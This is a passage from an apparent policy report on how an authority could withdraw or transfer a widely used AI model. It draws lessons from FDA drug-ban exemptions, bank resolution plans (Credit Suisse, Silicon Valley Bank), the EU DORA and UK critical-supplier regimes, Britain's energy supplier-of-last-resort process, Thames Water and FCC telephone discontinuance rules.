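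One of the factories belonged to Sun Pharma, a large Indian manufacturer. In 2022 inspectors found what looked like metal shavings on its equipment and water leaking near areas where it made sterile drugs. The FDA banned the factory but exempted more than a dozen of its drugs, and five were still exempt two and a half years later. Inspectors also found that staff at two factories owned by Intas, another Indian company, had destroyed or manipulated quality records. When the FDA banned both factories in 2023, it exempted more than 50 of their products.

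Intas was also central to the 2023 shortage of cisplatin, a common chemotherapy drug. After the FDA inspected one of its factories in November 2022, the company temporarily stopped production there. *Call to Action* (Cavazzoni, 2023), a presentation to the industry by Patrizia Cavazzoni, then head of the FDA's drug center, cites estimates that up to 500,000 American patients might have cancers that call for cisplatin or a related drug. Doctors turned to carboplatin, the usual second choice, but its manufacturers could not meet the extra demand, so it ran short too. If an AI model were withdrawn, its substitutes could similarly lack the computing power to meet the extra demand.

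The FDA responded by letting Qilu, a Chinese manufacturer, ship cisplatin that was not approved for the American market. The agency also exempted cisplatin and other scarce injectable drugs from the ban on Intas, Pharmaceutical Executive reported. In November 2023, about nine months after the FDA listed the shortage, Intas's American subsidiary announced that it was making cisplatin again.

By Cavazzoni's account, the company halted production itself, though some reports blamed the FDA. Citeline's *US FDA's Cavazzoni Criticizes Plant Shutdown That Triggered Serious Cisplatin Shortage* reports that she criticised the company for not contacting the agency first. The case is therefore good evidence of the harm a sudden withdrawal can do, but not of what happens when a regulator orders one.

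### The FDA's case for exemptions

Under Title 21 of the U.S. Code, if enforcement could reasonably cause or worsen a shortage of an important drug, the FDA must first weigh the risk to patients from the shortage against the risk from the violation. It can skip this step when there is an imminent risk of death or serious harm. Courts cannot review the result, and a manufacturer cannot use it as a defence, so nobody could use this duty to win a delay like the one Alegeus obtained. Congress introduced the requirement in 2012, let it lapse in 2017 and restored it in December 2022. Article 93 of the EU AI Act contains no comparable duty.

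The FDA defends the exemptions by arguing that shortages also harm patients. Janet Woodcock, who led its drug center for more than two decades, told ProPublica that the exemptions were a practical response and that the alternative might have been to buy from a "totally unknown manufacturer". The FDA also made exempted factories run extra checks supervised by outside consultants, and a former official argued that this made the chance of an unsafe drug tiny. The pressure to find supplies has continued. In June 2026, during a shortage of the cancer drug ifosfamide, the FDA was willing to consider factories that had never registered with it, according to Mint's *US FDA sends SOS to Indian drugmakers for critical cancer medicine* (2026).

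These safeguards rely on companies that the FDA had banned partly for unreliable or falsified testing, and the agency did not routinely test the exempted drugs itself. ProPublica found more than 600 complaints about exempted drugs from three factories, including reports of about 70 hospitalisations and nine deaths. The drugs may not have caused any of these outcomes. But because the FDA did not look for patterns in the complaints, it is impossible to say whether the exemptions did more harm than the shortages would have.

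The agency also kept the exemptions largely hidden. It first mentioned them to Congress in a footnote to a 2024 report, although since 2012 the law had required it to report annually on how it relaxed its rules to prevent shortages. Margaret Hamburg, its commissioner from 2009 to 2015, said she would have been disturbed to learn that the policy was open-ended. Publicizing the exemptions might have caused some patients to stop taking drugs they needed, but without that information, patients and doctors could not look for another manufacturer's version, and hardly anyone outside the agency could ask why an exemption had lasted for years.

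Exemptions might also reduce a factory's incentive to fix its problems, in line with the earlier argument about credibility, but the evidence is mixed. ProPublica says most of the factories on its list are no longer banned, and the FDA lifts a ban only after the necessary repairs. But ten of the 17 companies listed still had a banned factory in August 2025, and four of those were still receiving exemptions. Inspectors who returned to Sun's factory in June 2025 again faulted its investigations of quality problems. Without similar factories that received no exemptions for comparison, it is hard to tell how much difference the exemptions made.

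The FDA had helped create this dependence by granting Sun more than 250 generic drug approvals from the late 2000s onwards, while the company was accumulating violations. Peter Baker, a former inspector, said of such manufacturers, "They grew to be monsters and now we can't go back." Woodcock said the agency had feared lawsuits if it refused new drugs because of a company's past record. Refusing some of those approvals would have disrupted treatment for far fewer patients than banning the factories later.

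### Where the comparison with medicines fails

The people who take a drug bear most of its risks, and they would also be hurt by a shortage. A cancer patient might reasonably prefer a drug from a dirty factory to no drug at all, although the FDA's secrecy kept patients from making that choice. A similar judgment could make sense for an AI model that sometimes gives its users bad medical advice. But if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the victims might never have used it. Weighing the danger against the benefit to dependent firms would then mean asking outsiders to bear a risk for other people's convenience.

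A drug regulator can also limit an exemption to one product more easily than an AI developer can limit one to a single use of a model. The FDA could admit Sun's scarce drugs and block the rest of the factory's output because each shipment contains a particular product. An AI developer that kept a model running only for hospitals would still be running the whole model and would still face the risk of stolen accounts described earlier.

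## Bank resolution planning

DigiCert and the FDA were already dealing with a problem when they had to decide which customers to spare. Bank regulators try to settle such questions in advance with resolution plans, which describe how to close a failing bank while keeping its essential services running. The plans exist because governments have repeatedly found that they could not let large banks fail.

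### Why banks need a special procedure

When an ordinary company cannot pay its debts, a bankruptcy court can halt its payments while working out what each creditor should get. A large bank's customers could not wait that long. Employers with money in the bank would miss their payrolls, and other banks expecting payments from it might run short of money. In September 2008 the US government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers go bankrupt, and the panic that followed persuaded governments to rescue other financial companies with public money. Those rescues gave creditors good reason to expect another the next time.

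The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) describes resolution as managing a failing institution so that its vital economic functions continue, while shareholders and the creditors without insurance or collateral take the losses. The board coordinates national financial authorities. Its standard for resolution, the Key Attributes, lists the powers those authorities should have, including the power to act without the consent of the bank, its shareholders or its creditors. The G20 endorsed the standard in November 2011.

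### How a resolution works

Resolution planners start by identifying a bank's critical functions. If a bank runs the payroll for most employers in a region and also trades bonds for its own profit, payroll would count as critical but bond trading would not, because stopping payroll would leave people unpaid who have never dealt with the bank.

Planners can misjudge whether a bank performs critical functions. The Bank of England had concluded that the British subsidiary of Silicon Valley Bank, an American bank for technology companies, performed none, so it planned to put the subsidiary through insolvency if it failed. When the subsidiary collapsed in March 2023, officials considered that its customers were concentrated in one part of the economy and looked for a way to keep the accounts open. They sold it to HSBC for £1 over a weekend.

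The planners then trace what each critical function needs. Payroll depends on computers, software licences, trained staff and connections to payment systems. Some of these may belong to another company in the same group. Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary relied on its American parent for technology and systems, so it could not have survived on its own.

When the bank fails, the authority moves the critical functions to a healthy buyer. If no buyer is ready, it can move them to a bridge bank, a temporary bank that the authority controls until it finds a buyer. The shareholders' stakes and many of the debts stay in the old bank. A global bank may be too large for anyone to buy, so authorities usually plan a bail-in instead. They cancel the existing shares and turn some of the bank's debt into new shares. The lenders who held that debt become the bank's owners, and the bank keeps operating.

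Many of the bank's contracts let the other side end them if the bank gets into trouble. If everyone did so at once, there would be little left to transfer. The authority can therefore impose a stay, which freezes these rights, normally for no more than two business days. If the new bank takes over a contract and keeps to its terms, the other side cannot end it merely because of the resolution.

The bank's employees and suppliers also have to keep working. A plan may include supply contracts that survive a change of owner and bonuses for essential staff who stay. Even if the new bank is solvent, it needs cash to pay staff and suppliers and to meet withdrawals. The Financial Stability Board found that a resolution is harder when a bank cannot quickly produce information for buyers or carry out its staff-retention plan.

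### Living wills and the "credible" test

Section 165(d) of the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the largest banking groups to write plans, known as living wills, for their own failure. Each plan must describe a strategy for "rapid and orderly resolution" under ordinary bankruptcy law. In 2016 the requirement covered groups with at least $50 billion in assets (Mondaq, 2016).

The Federal Reserve reviews the plans with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes over failed banks. The two agencies can reject a plan if they jointly find that it is not credible or would not allow an orderly resolution in bankruptcy. "Credible" here means that the plan would work, whereas a credible threat, in the sense used earlier, also requires an authority that would want to carry it out.

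In April 2016 the agencies announced their decisions on the plans of eight American banks they considered important to the whole financial system. They rejected five plans, from Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo (Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016)). They found weaknesses in the plans of Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley but did not jointly reject either. Citigroup's plan had shortcomings, but neither agency thought they made it unworkable. The agencies reviewed seven areas, including each bank's access to cash, its derivatives trading and whether its legal structure was simple enough to take apart (FindKnowDo's *Federal Reserve and FDIC Explain Recent Resolution Planning Determinations*).

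The five banks had until 1 October to correct their plans. The Federal Reserve (2016) warned that the agencies could impose stricter requirements on any bank that failed to do so. Four passed in December, but Wells Fargo did not (ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators Issue Determinations on Revised SIFI Resolution Plans* (2016)). The agencies then barred Wells Fargo from setting up foreign banking units or buying non-bank companies.

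Like the later cap on TD Bank's growth, this sanction pressured the bank without interrupting anyone's service. An AI authority could use a similar cap to make a developer file an adequate plan. It is less certain whether the approved plans would work. None of the eight banks has failed since, so the agencies have tested these plans only on paper.

### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse, one of Switzerland's two global banks, came closest to a real test of resolution planning. In early October 2022 its customers were withdrawing up to 15 billion Swiss francs a day. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had been meeting intensively with its foreign counterparts since that summer. They prepared a bail-in, and FINMA cut the time it would need to launch one from as much as ten days to five.

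A second run on Credit Suisse began on 15 March 2023, days after Silicon Valley Bank failed in the United States. By Sunday 19 March the bail-in was ready. It would have wiped out the shareholders, installed new managers and turned more than 50 billion francs of debt into capital. The bank would have reopened on Monday with capital worth about 44% of its risk-weighted assets, far more than regulators normally require. The foreign authorities told the Financial Stability Board that they had been ready to support the bail-in.

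The Swiss government instead arranged a takeover by UBS, the country's other global bank. An emergency decree let the deal proceed without a vote by either bank's shareholders. The government agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses on certain assets after UBS had absorbed the first 5 billion, and the central bank offered up to 200 billion francs in loans. Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares worth 3 billion francs. Holders of 16 billion francs of its riskiest bonds received nothing, although in a resolution the shareholders would have lost everything before the bondholders lost anything.

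The officials said they feared that imposing losses on bondholders in such nervous markets might spread the panic, and they doubted that customers would trust a recapitalised Credit Suisse standing alone. Converting bonds held by Americans into shares also raised problems under US securities law, which FINMA and the bank's lawyers had worked on for months but could not fully resolve. Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, said she had little choice and did not want Switzerland to experiment by becoming the first country to close a global bank, according to BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023).

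The Financial Stability Board nevertheless concluded that the international framework was sound, because it had given the Swiss an alternative they could have carried out. FINMA says it would have ordered the bail-in that Sunday if the merger talks had failed. The preparations also made the merger easier, since the bank could value its assets and report its cash position quickly. The public loans were repaid by the end of May, and UBS gave up the guarantee in August without using it.

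This defence is reasonable, but it comes from the body that wrote the standard, and it shows only that the plan could have been carried out. Other people close to the events were less worried about using the plan. A group of experts advising the Swiss government interviewed foreign officials and private institutions, most of whom thought the risk of a global financial crisis was considerably smaller than Swiss officials did. Thirteen large investors told the board that the market had mostly expected a resolution.

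A minister who orders the first closure of a global bank will get the blame if it goes badly, however good the plan is. The first authority to withdraw an established AI model would face much the same risk. Regular exercises might help by giving officials some experience before they have to decide. Having more than one plan would help too. Swiss authorities had prepared a bail-in for Credit Suisse but no sale within the resolution procedure, because they thought the bank too large and complex to sell whole. The Financial Stability Board now advises authorities to prepare more than one method.

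### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold to raise cash. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and were preparing to withdraw another $100 billion the morning after. California's banking regulator closed the bank on 10 March and put the FDIC in charge.

The FDIC first followed its standard procedure. It made insured deposits available through a new bank and told customers with larger balances that they would receive part of their uninsured money within a week. Any further payment would depend on how much the failed bank's assets sold for. Two days later the authorities invoked the systemic risk exception for both Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank in New York. The exception lets the FDIC depart from the cheapest method of resolution if that method would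 seriously damage the economy. This allowed the FDIC to protect every depositor at both banks in full.

The FDIC estimated that protecting the uninsured deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank would cost $15.8 billion, which the law requires it to recover from other banks. Shareholders lost their investments, and most senior executives lost their jobs. The FDIC ran each bank's remaining business through a bridge bank. It sold most of Signature's business within one week and Silicon Valley Bank's deposits and loans within two.

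Zhang (2026), in the *Iowa Law Review*, takes the episode as evidence against the post-2008 reforms. Banks, lawyers and regulators had spent many hours on living wills and on a separate power for the FDIC to take over giant financial companies, but "nobody seemed to bother" with either during the panic.

However, these banks had barely begun resolution planning. Congress raised the threshold for living wills in 2018, which left Silicon Valley Bank's parent company outside the rule. The bank itself filed its first plan in December 2022 under a separate FDIC rule, and officials were still reviewing it when the bank failed. Signature's first plan was not due until June 2023. The FDIC did benefit from general preparation, because its staff had rehearsed setting up bridge banks and knew their roles. The failures are therefore better evidence about the rules' coverage than about the value of planning.

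Regulators had not classed any of these banks as globally important, but their failures threatened others because many banks had similar customers and sources of funding. An AI authority that required plans only from the largest developers could make the same mistake. For example, most of the software that hospitals use to sort scans might depend on a small company's model, and the authority might not notice this dependence until someone proposed to withdraw the model.

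Silicon Valley Bank's customers usually had accounts elsewhere, so they could move their money within hours, which helped to destroy the bank. Bank regulators therefore prepare a closure in secret and carry it out over a weekend. By contrast, a suspect AI model becomes less disruptive to withdraw as customers leave it. Unless the danger is urgent, an AI authority could announce its plans months ahead and encourage customers to switch, provided that the substitutes had enough computing power to serve them.

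### The EU's rules for banks' technology suppliers

The closest existing law on technology suppliers is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). It has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Unlike a living will, which covers a bank's own failure, DORA requires the bank to prepare for the loss of a supplier.

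The European Union's *Chapter V* requires financial firms to have an exit strategy for every technology service that supports a critical or important function. The strategy must cover the supplier's failure, a decline in the quality of its service and the end of the contract. Firms must also identify alternatives and test their plans. An insurer would presumably need an exit strategy for a language model it used to decide claims, but probably not if it used the model only to write advertisements. The law thus concentrates preparation where a loss would do the most damage, as Farhi and Tirole recommend for banks.

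EU supervisors also designate certain suppliers as critical to the financial sector as a whole. They consider how a supplier's failure would affect the sector, how important its customers are, how far critical functions rely on it and how difficult it would be to replace. The difficulty of replacement includes the cost and time of moving to another supplier, according to the text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2025). Together, these criteria come close to measuring downstream dependence as defined earlier. The supervisors take their data from registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). An AI authority has no comparable register for the rest of the economy.

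The first list, published on 18 November 2025, named 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, and data centre and telecommunications companies (TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* (2025)). The supervisors must update the list every year. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) points out that a global outage on the day of publication showed that financial firms can also depend on unlisted suppliers, which are often subcontractors of listed ones.

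Each critical supplier has a lead overseer, one of three EU supervisory authorities, which can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. The overseer can fine a supplier that withholds information, obstructs an inspection or fails to report what it has done. The fine can reach 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover per day for up to six months, or about half a percent of a year's turnover in total. However, a supplier may reject the recommendations if it explains why. The overseer then relies mainly on publicising the refusal and on national supervisors, which can act against the supplier's customers.

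### Suspending a supplier under Article 42

The European Union's *Article 42 Follow-up by competent authorities* (2022) sets out how supervisors can make financial firms stop using a supplier's service. The supplier has 60 days to accept the overseer's recommendations or give its reasons for refusing. National supervisors tell the affected financial firms about the risks, which the firms must take into account. If a firm does too little, its supervisor warns it that a decision may follow within 60 days. As a last resort, the supervisor can then order the firm to suspend all or part of its use of the service until the supplier has dealt with the risks, or to end the contract.

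The supervisor must weigh several criteria before deciding. Most concern the supplier's conduct:

- how serious the failure to comply is, and how long it has lasted
- whether it has revealed serious weaknesses in the supplier's management and controls
- whether it made a financial crime possible
- whether it was deliberate or negligent

The supervisor must also consider whether a suspension would endanger the financial firm's continued operation despite the firm's efforts to avoid disruption. If it has consulted the authority responsible for the supplier's cybersecurity, it also considers that authority's opinion. It must then give firms the time they need to change their contracts and carry out their exit plans, and the supplier must cooperate fully with them.

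Article 42 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) deals with dependence much more fully than Article 93 of the EU AI Act. DORA requires financial firms to prepare an exit, makes the supervisor consider how disruptive an order to stop using a supplier would be, and gives the firms time to leave. The order applies only to financial firms, so the supplier's other customers keep their service. The overseer must also try to minimise disruption to those customers, and the supplier can submit evidence of how a recommendation would affect them.

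The procedure would be far too slow for an emergency, since the supplier has two months just to reply. It suits cases where a developer has neglected its duties for a long time, rather than cases where a model is currently helping criminals. No supervisor appears to have used the power yet. If a supervisor found that the exit plans did not work, it might be as reluctant to order a suspension as the Swiss authorities were to order a bail-in.

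Another rule in DORA could have a larger effect. Financial firms may use a critical supplier based outside the EU only if the supplier sets up a subsidiary there within 12 months of being designated as critical. A designated American AI developer that refused would lose all its financial customers in the EU, and no supervisor would have to weigh the disruption first.

### The UK's critical third parties

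The UK has had a similar regime since January 2025, but there the financial regulators recommend a supplier and the Treasury decides whether to designate it. HM Treasury (2024) expected this to take about six months per supplier. Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties* describes this as more flexible than the EU's approach because the timetable is only indicative. The British regulators can also give a supplier binding instructions or restrict the services it provides to financial firms.

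The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle (FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026)). Oversight applies only to those of a supplier's services that are systemically important to the financial sector. There is no limit on the number of designations, and HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026) allows for more.

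As of December 2026, neither the EU nor the UK appears to have designated OpenAI, Anthropic or any other company whose main business is developing AI models. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to such models through their clouds, so a British bank that uses Claude through Amazon may be buying it from a supervised supplier. The regulators would oversee that service only if the Treasury considered it systemic. Even then, supervision of Amazon would do little to prepare the bank for an order against Anthropic, because such an order could make Claude unavailable while Amazon's servers were working normally.

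### What a resolution plan for a model would contain

Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan of this kind for an AI company. Developers' safety frameworks focus on preventing harm and contain little about how customers would manage if prevention failed. The closest proposals are the scenarios by O'Brien and colleagues described earlier, in which a company keeps safety-critical customers connected or moves them to a less capable system. The table below adapts the parts of a bank's plan to a developer that has lost an authority's trust but whose model is safe to run.

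| Part of a bank's plan | Equivalent for a model |
|---|---|
| Critical functions | A list of hospitals, utilities and other critical users, traced through their software vendors, with the time each would need to switch |
| Shared services | An inventory of the weights, the software and computers that run them, the safety filters, and customers' accounts and fine-tuned versions, with the owner of each |
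| Bridge bank or buyer | A named operator, probably a cloud company that already hosts the model, with a licence that begins when the authority orders the transfer |
| Contract stays | Terms that prevent cloud hosts and software licensors from leaving merely because the developer has lost its permission |
| Staff and suppliers | Bonuses for the engineers who keep the model running, and enough cash to pay suppliers until customers' fees reach the new operator |

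The developer would write the plan and the authority would review it, as with a bank's living will. Paper reviews can establish little about banks, so a review alone would not be enough here. Once a year, the named operator could run the model for a sample of customers without the developer's help. This would quickly reveal problems such as a missing software licence or a safety filter that only the developer's staff knew how to update.

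Transferring a popular model to a new operator should be easier in some ways than closing a bank. A failing bank has usually lost money that somebody must replace, whereas the model earns fees that might cover its running costs under the new operator. If a cloud company already has the weights on its servers, it may not need to move them. Customers might only need to change the address and key in their software.

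The legal side would be harder. Bank authorities can take control of a bank because the law gives them that power and owners know it when they invest. None of the legal powers over AI described earlier appears to let an authority hand a private company's model to somebody else. A legislature would have to create that power, decide how much to pay the developer, and settle who is liable if the model causes harm under its new operator. If the plan required an extra copy of the weights, thieves would have another place to steal them from.

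Only a few companies have enough computing power to take over running a widely used model, and most of them sell competing models. The Financial Stability Board warns that repeated takeovers by large banks could worsen the too-big-to-fail problem, and UBS is now much larger than before it absorbed Credit Suisse. Handing models to the biggest cloud companies would similarly leave more firms dependent on fewer suppliers. An authority could limit this by making the arrangement temporary and requiring the new operator to sell the business or help customers leave.

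A plan like this would make the threat to the developer much more believable. In the earlier example, the authority hesitated because withdrawal would cost dependent firms $2 billion. If the service continued under another operator, those firms would lose very little, while the developer would still lose a business earning $10 billion a year. The firms would have less reason to prepare substitutes because they would expect the service to continue, but that would seldom matter when the problem is an unfit developer.

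### When the model itself is dangerous

Bank resolution separates a useful service from the people who mismanaged it. A service such as payroll processing is not itself harmful, so the authority can keep it running and remove the owner. When an AI model is dangerous, the service itself is the hazard, so replacing the developer would not remove it, and a bridge operator might have less experience controlling the model than the developer did.

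The plan would have to move customers to another model instead of moving the model to a new operator. The list of critical users and the estimates of how long each needs to switch would still be useful. The plan would also need a replacement model that those users had already tested and a developer that had agreed to take them on.

Capacity would then be the main constraint. Suppose, with invented figures, that a competitor's service is as large as the withdrawn one and has 20% of its capacity to spare, so it cannot take every customer. If the 500 firms with the most to lose account for 10% of the withdrawn model's traffic, the competitor could serve them all with half its spare capacity. But if it accepted customers in the order they applied, marketing agencies might use up that capacity before hospitals had finished their checks. The plan would need an agreed order of priority, much as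 DigiCert needed a list of exceptional customers before its deadline.

Such a plan costs more than one for an unfit developer because it requires reserved capacity and tests on the second model. It also protects fewer firms. Those outside the priority list would lose the service at once, so the authority would still have to accept considerable disruption.

Some dangers may involve only part of what a model does. If a model is dangerous only because it can find flaws in software, an operator might filter those requests and keep serving everyone else. This works only if determined attackers cannot get past the filter, which someone must first build and test. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days before it returned with a new filter, so a plan that relied on a repaired version would need to keep hospitals and banks running on something else for weeks.

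## Continuity rules for energy, water and telephone service

Britain moved the customers of 28 failed energy suppliers to new ones in less than a year without cutting anyone off, whereas the plans for closing a global bank remain untested. Utility law protects customers in two ways. It can forbid a provider to stop serving them without a regulator's permission, which gives them time to find another. American telephone law relies mainly on this rule. The law can also arrange for another provider to take over, which is the main protection in British energy law. A duty to keep serving does little good once a company has run out of money, and a takeover works only if another provider can supply the service.

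### Britain's supplier of last resort

An energy supplier in Britain is a retailer that buys gas and electricity on the wholesale market and sells them to homes and businesses. It need not own any power stations, pipes or cables. If it fails, energy keeps flowing to its customers, but someone else must pay for that energy and bill them.

Ofgem's *Guidance on supplier of last resort and energy supply company administration orders* (2016) explains how Ofgem, the energy regulator, replaces a failed supplier:

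1. The supplier, or a creditor that wants to put it into insolvency, gives Ofgem and the government at least 14 days' notice. Ofgem would rather see the business sold than intervene.
2. Ofgem gathers information about the customers. The network companies know where the meters are and how much energy passes through them, but only the failing supplier has the billing details.
3. Ofgem sends other suppliers a summary and usually gives them four to six hours to explain how they would buy the extra energy, answer customers' calls and treat customers whose accounts are in credit. They have to reply even if they don't want the customers.
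4. Ofgem chooses a successor. It prefers volunteers, but it can appoint an unwilling supplier if that company could take the customers without significantly harming its service to existing ones.
5. Ofgem revokes the failed company's licence and appoints the successor from the same moment. Once a company is insolvent, Ofgem needs to give only 24 hours' notice of revocation.
6. The successor writes to the customers, who now have a contract with it without having signed anything. They can leave without paying a fee. The appointment lasts up to six months, after which the successor keeps the customers who have stayed but must charge them its normal rates.

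Customers are never without a supplier, so Ofgem does not have to choose between cutting them off and leaving a failed company in business.

Ofgem can appoint a replacement only when a supplier fails. A gas supplier relies on a shipper, a company that arranges for gas to travel through the pipes, and Ofgem cannot replace a failed shipper. An AI scheme that named a substitute developer but no substitute cloud host would have a similar gap.

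### The failures of 2021 and 2022

Wholesale gas prices rose almost sixfold between February and December 2021, while a price cap limited what suppliers could charge many households. Between July 2021 and May 2022, 29 suppliers failed, according to *The energy supplier market* (2022), a report by Britain's National Audit Office. For 28 of them, the energy regulator Ofgem used its supplier-of-last-resort process to move nearly 2.4 million customers to other suppliers, an average of about 86,000 per failed supplier. None of those customers lost their supply.

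Customers did lose some of the terms of their old accounts. Citizens Advice, a consumer charity, estimated that the average customer paid £30 a month more for the rest of the original contract. Some people in debt lost their repayment plans. A firm whose AI service moved to a new operator might also keep the service but lose a negotiated price.

In June 2022, Ofgem's best estimate of the cost was £2.7 billion. This added about £94 per customer when spread across all energy bills, and equalled roughly £1,100 for each customer who moved. About £300 million of it replaced payments that the failed suppliers had missed to schemes supporting renewable energy. Most of the claims approved by then were for wholesale energy that cost more than the price cap allowed suppliers to charge. The total therefore mainly reflects the price of gas that winter and is a poor guide to the cost of moving an account.

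The National Audit Office partly blamed Ofgem. Before 2019 the regulator had what it called a "low bar" for new suppliers. It did not examine their finances in detail and never formally refused a licence application. It expected some suppliers to fail in a competitive market and saw its role as limiting the disruption. Many fragile companies entered the market, and the public paid when they collapsed.

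A dependable takeover procedure may therefore make a regulator more willing to revoke licences but less careful about granting them. The procedure was probably not the only reason Ofgem was lenient, because Ofgem also wanted new companies to compete with the large established ones.

### Bulb and special administration

Bulb, the 29th supplier, had about 1.5 million customers when it failed in November 2021, around 17 times the average for the other 28. Ofgem did not appoint a successor. With the government's consent, it asked the High Court to put Bulb into special administration, a form of insolvency in which the company has to keep serving its customers.

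The court appoints an administrator, who must keep supplying energy at the lowest practicable cost until the company is rescued or sold, or its customers move elsewhere. The government can lend the company money. The *Memorandum of Understanding* from BEIS, then the energy department, describes this regime as a contingency for large suppliers in case Ofgem cannot appoint a supplier of last resort. The UK Government says the regime was also meant to stop a large failure from spreading through the market.

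Bulb's size thus seems to have blocked the ordinary procedure, though it may not have been the only obstacle. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into Bulb Energy* (2023) reports only that Ofgem considered special administration the most appropriate way to protect Bulb's customers. A successor would have had to buy energy for 1.5 million customers at prices it could not fully pass on, just after the industry had absorbed the customers of many other failed suppliers. A large competitor might have been able to take on Bulb's customers in a calmer year.

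Advisers contacted 77 potential buyers for Bulb in February 2022, and the two that showed interest in the first round never made a final bid. By June the only bidder was Octopus Energy, which needed government help to finance the deal. In December the government used a transfer scheme for the first time to move Bulb's customers and licence to a new company that Octopus bought, so nobody had to revoke the licence. The purchase made Octopus the third-largest energy supplier in Britain.

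| | 28 smaller suppliers | Bulb |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 2.4 million | 1.5 million |
| Who served them | Another supplier, from the moment of revocation | An administrator for 13 months, then Octopus |
| Interruption to supply | None | None |
| Estimated cost | £2.7 billion (June 2022) | £3.02 billion before repayments (January 2023) |

The two costs are not directly comparable. The National Audit Office expected Octopus's repayments to reduce the cost of Bulb to about £240 million. The UK Government later confirmed that it did not expect to recover everything and intended to collect the shortfall from energy consumers. The estimates also changed with the price of gas. In late 2022, official forecasters had put the cost at £6.5 billion, according to City A.M.'s *Cost of bailing out failed firm Bulb Energy balloons to £6.5bn*.

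Bulb's size protected its customers but not its owners, since its parent company went into administration on the same day. Its size also made removing it from the market slower and meant that a large public loan was needed. The regulator could act because the government had created a second procedure years earlier and prepared to use it. An AI authority that could only move customers to a competitor might be unable to act against the largest developer it regulates.

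However, Bulb and the other 28 suppliers had run out of money, so their failures do not show whether Ofgem would remove a large supplier that was solvent but kept breaking the rules. The law does allow a court to put a solvent supplier into special administration if there are grounds for winding it up in the public interest.

Tomato Energy came closer to having its licence revoked for misconduct. In September 2025 Ofgem found that the company had not kept enough cash available and gave it three months to comply, after which Ofgem might consider revoking its licence. In October Ofgem proposed a £1.5 million fine. Tomato went into administration on 5 November, before the three months were up, and Ofgem began looking for a supplier of last resort.

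### Who pays for a transfer

A successor can claim back costs it cannot otherwise recover. The energy networks pay the claim and pass it on through their charges, so it ends up on everyone's bills. Ofgem's *Last Resort Supply Payment claims minded-to positions 2025* explains that these payments keep suppliers willing to take on the customers of failed companies, and that they protect customers whose accounts are in credit.

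The arrangement let the failed suppliers' creditors, and possibly their shareholders, benefit at the public's expense. Some of these suppliers held contracts to buy energy later at the old, lower prices, and the contracts became very valuable as prices rose. When a supplier failed, its administrators could sell the contracts to pay creditors and perhaps shareholders. The successor had to buy energy at the new price and could charge the public the difference. Current News' *Ofgem policy update to reduce cost to consumer of supplier failures* cites an estimate that the failed suppliers could have covered 60% of the payments to successors during the crisis, excluding customers' credit balances.

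Ofgem's *SoLR Levy Offset* changed this from 1 October 2025. Every supplier must now promise to repay the networks for these claims if it fails, and the networks can recover the money from its remaining assets. If there are none, the public still pays. Settling the claims has also taken years. In 2026, Ofgem's *Last Resort Supply Payment claims minded-to positions 2026* still covered EDF's claims for taking on the customers of Utility Point and Zog Energy, which both failed in 2021.

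### Water and the case of Thames Water

Households in England cannot choose their water company, because each company owns the pipes in its area. No competitor could therefore take over a company's customers within hours. The government also normally has to give very long notice, commonly cited as 25 years, before ending a company's licence. Special administration instead lets an administrator run the company while the government looks for a new owner.

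Thames Water, which has about 16 million customers and debts of around £20 billion, may test this arrangement. LBC's *Thames Water unveils proposals to push back debts due amid rescue deal* reports that emergency loans should keep the company running until autumn 2027. Reuters' *Thames Water’s creditors offer $4.58 billion in equity in rescue bid* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 the company's senior creditors offered to put in £3.5 billion of equity and write off £6.4 billion, about 40% of the main class of debt. They would also lend the company more than £6.5 billion.

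LBC's *Thames Water creditors submit final £10bn rescue plan to get Government backing* reports that the creditors would set aside £1.47 billion to fix the company's problems if Ofwat, the water regulator, temporarily excused it from certain penalties for poor performance. Ofwat is reviewing the offer. The main alternative is special administration, and in September the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced plans for laws that would make it easier to take failing water companies into public ownership.

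Money may be a better explanation than dependence on water alone for why the government has held back, since the taps would keep running under an administrator. Bulb needed a public loan of more than £1 billion in its first 13 months of administration, and Thames Water has about ten times as many customers and a pipe network to repair. The creditors' request also shows that investors in an irreplaceable company may be able to bargain over how strictly the rules apply to it. A continuity procedure weakens their position only if they believe the government is willing to pay for it.

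### Permission to stop telephone service

American telephone companies that provide domestic service under section 214 of the Communications Act need approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before they discontinue it. Under the rules in force in 2021, a company could receive permission 31 days after the FCC accepted its application for filing, or 60 days if it had a dominant position in the market. The FCC considers, among other things, whether customers can get an adequate replacement. For international services, a company had to give its customers 30 days' notice.

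This duty applies to a company that wants to stop providing a service. No other provider takes over its customers' accounts, and the rule assumes that customers can find a replacement themselves. It also gives the regulator a chance to discover that a service is hard to replace before it ends. No AI authority currently has that chance when a developer retires a model.

### The revocation of China Telecom Americas' authority

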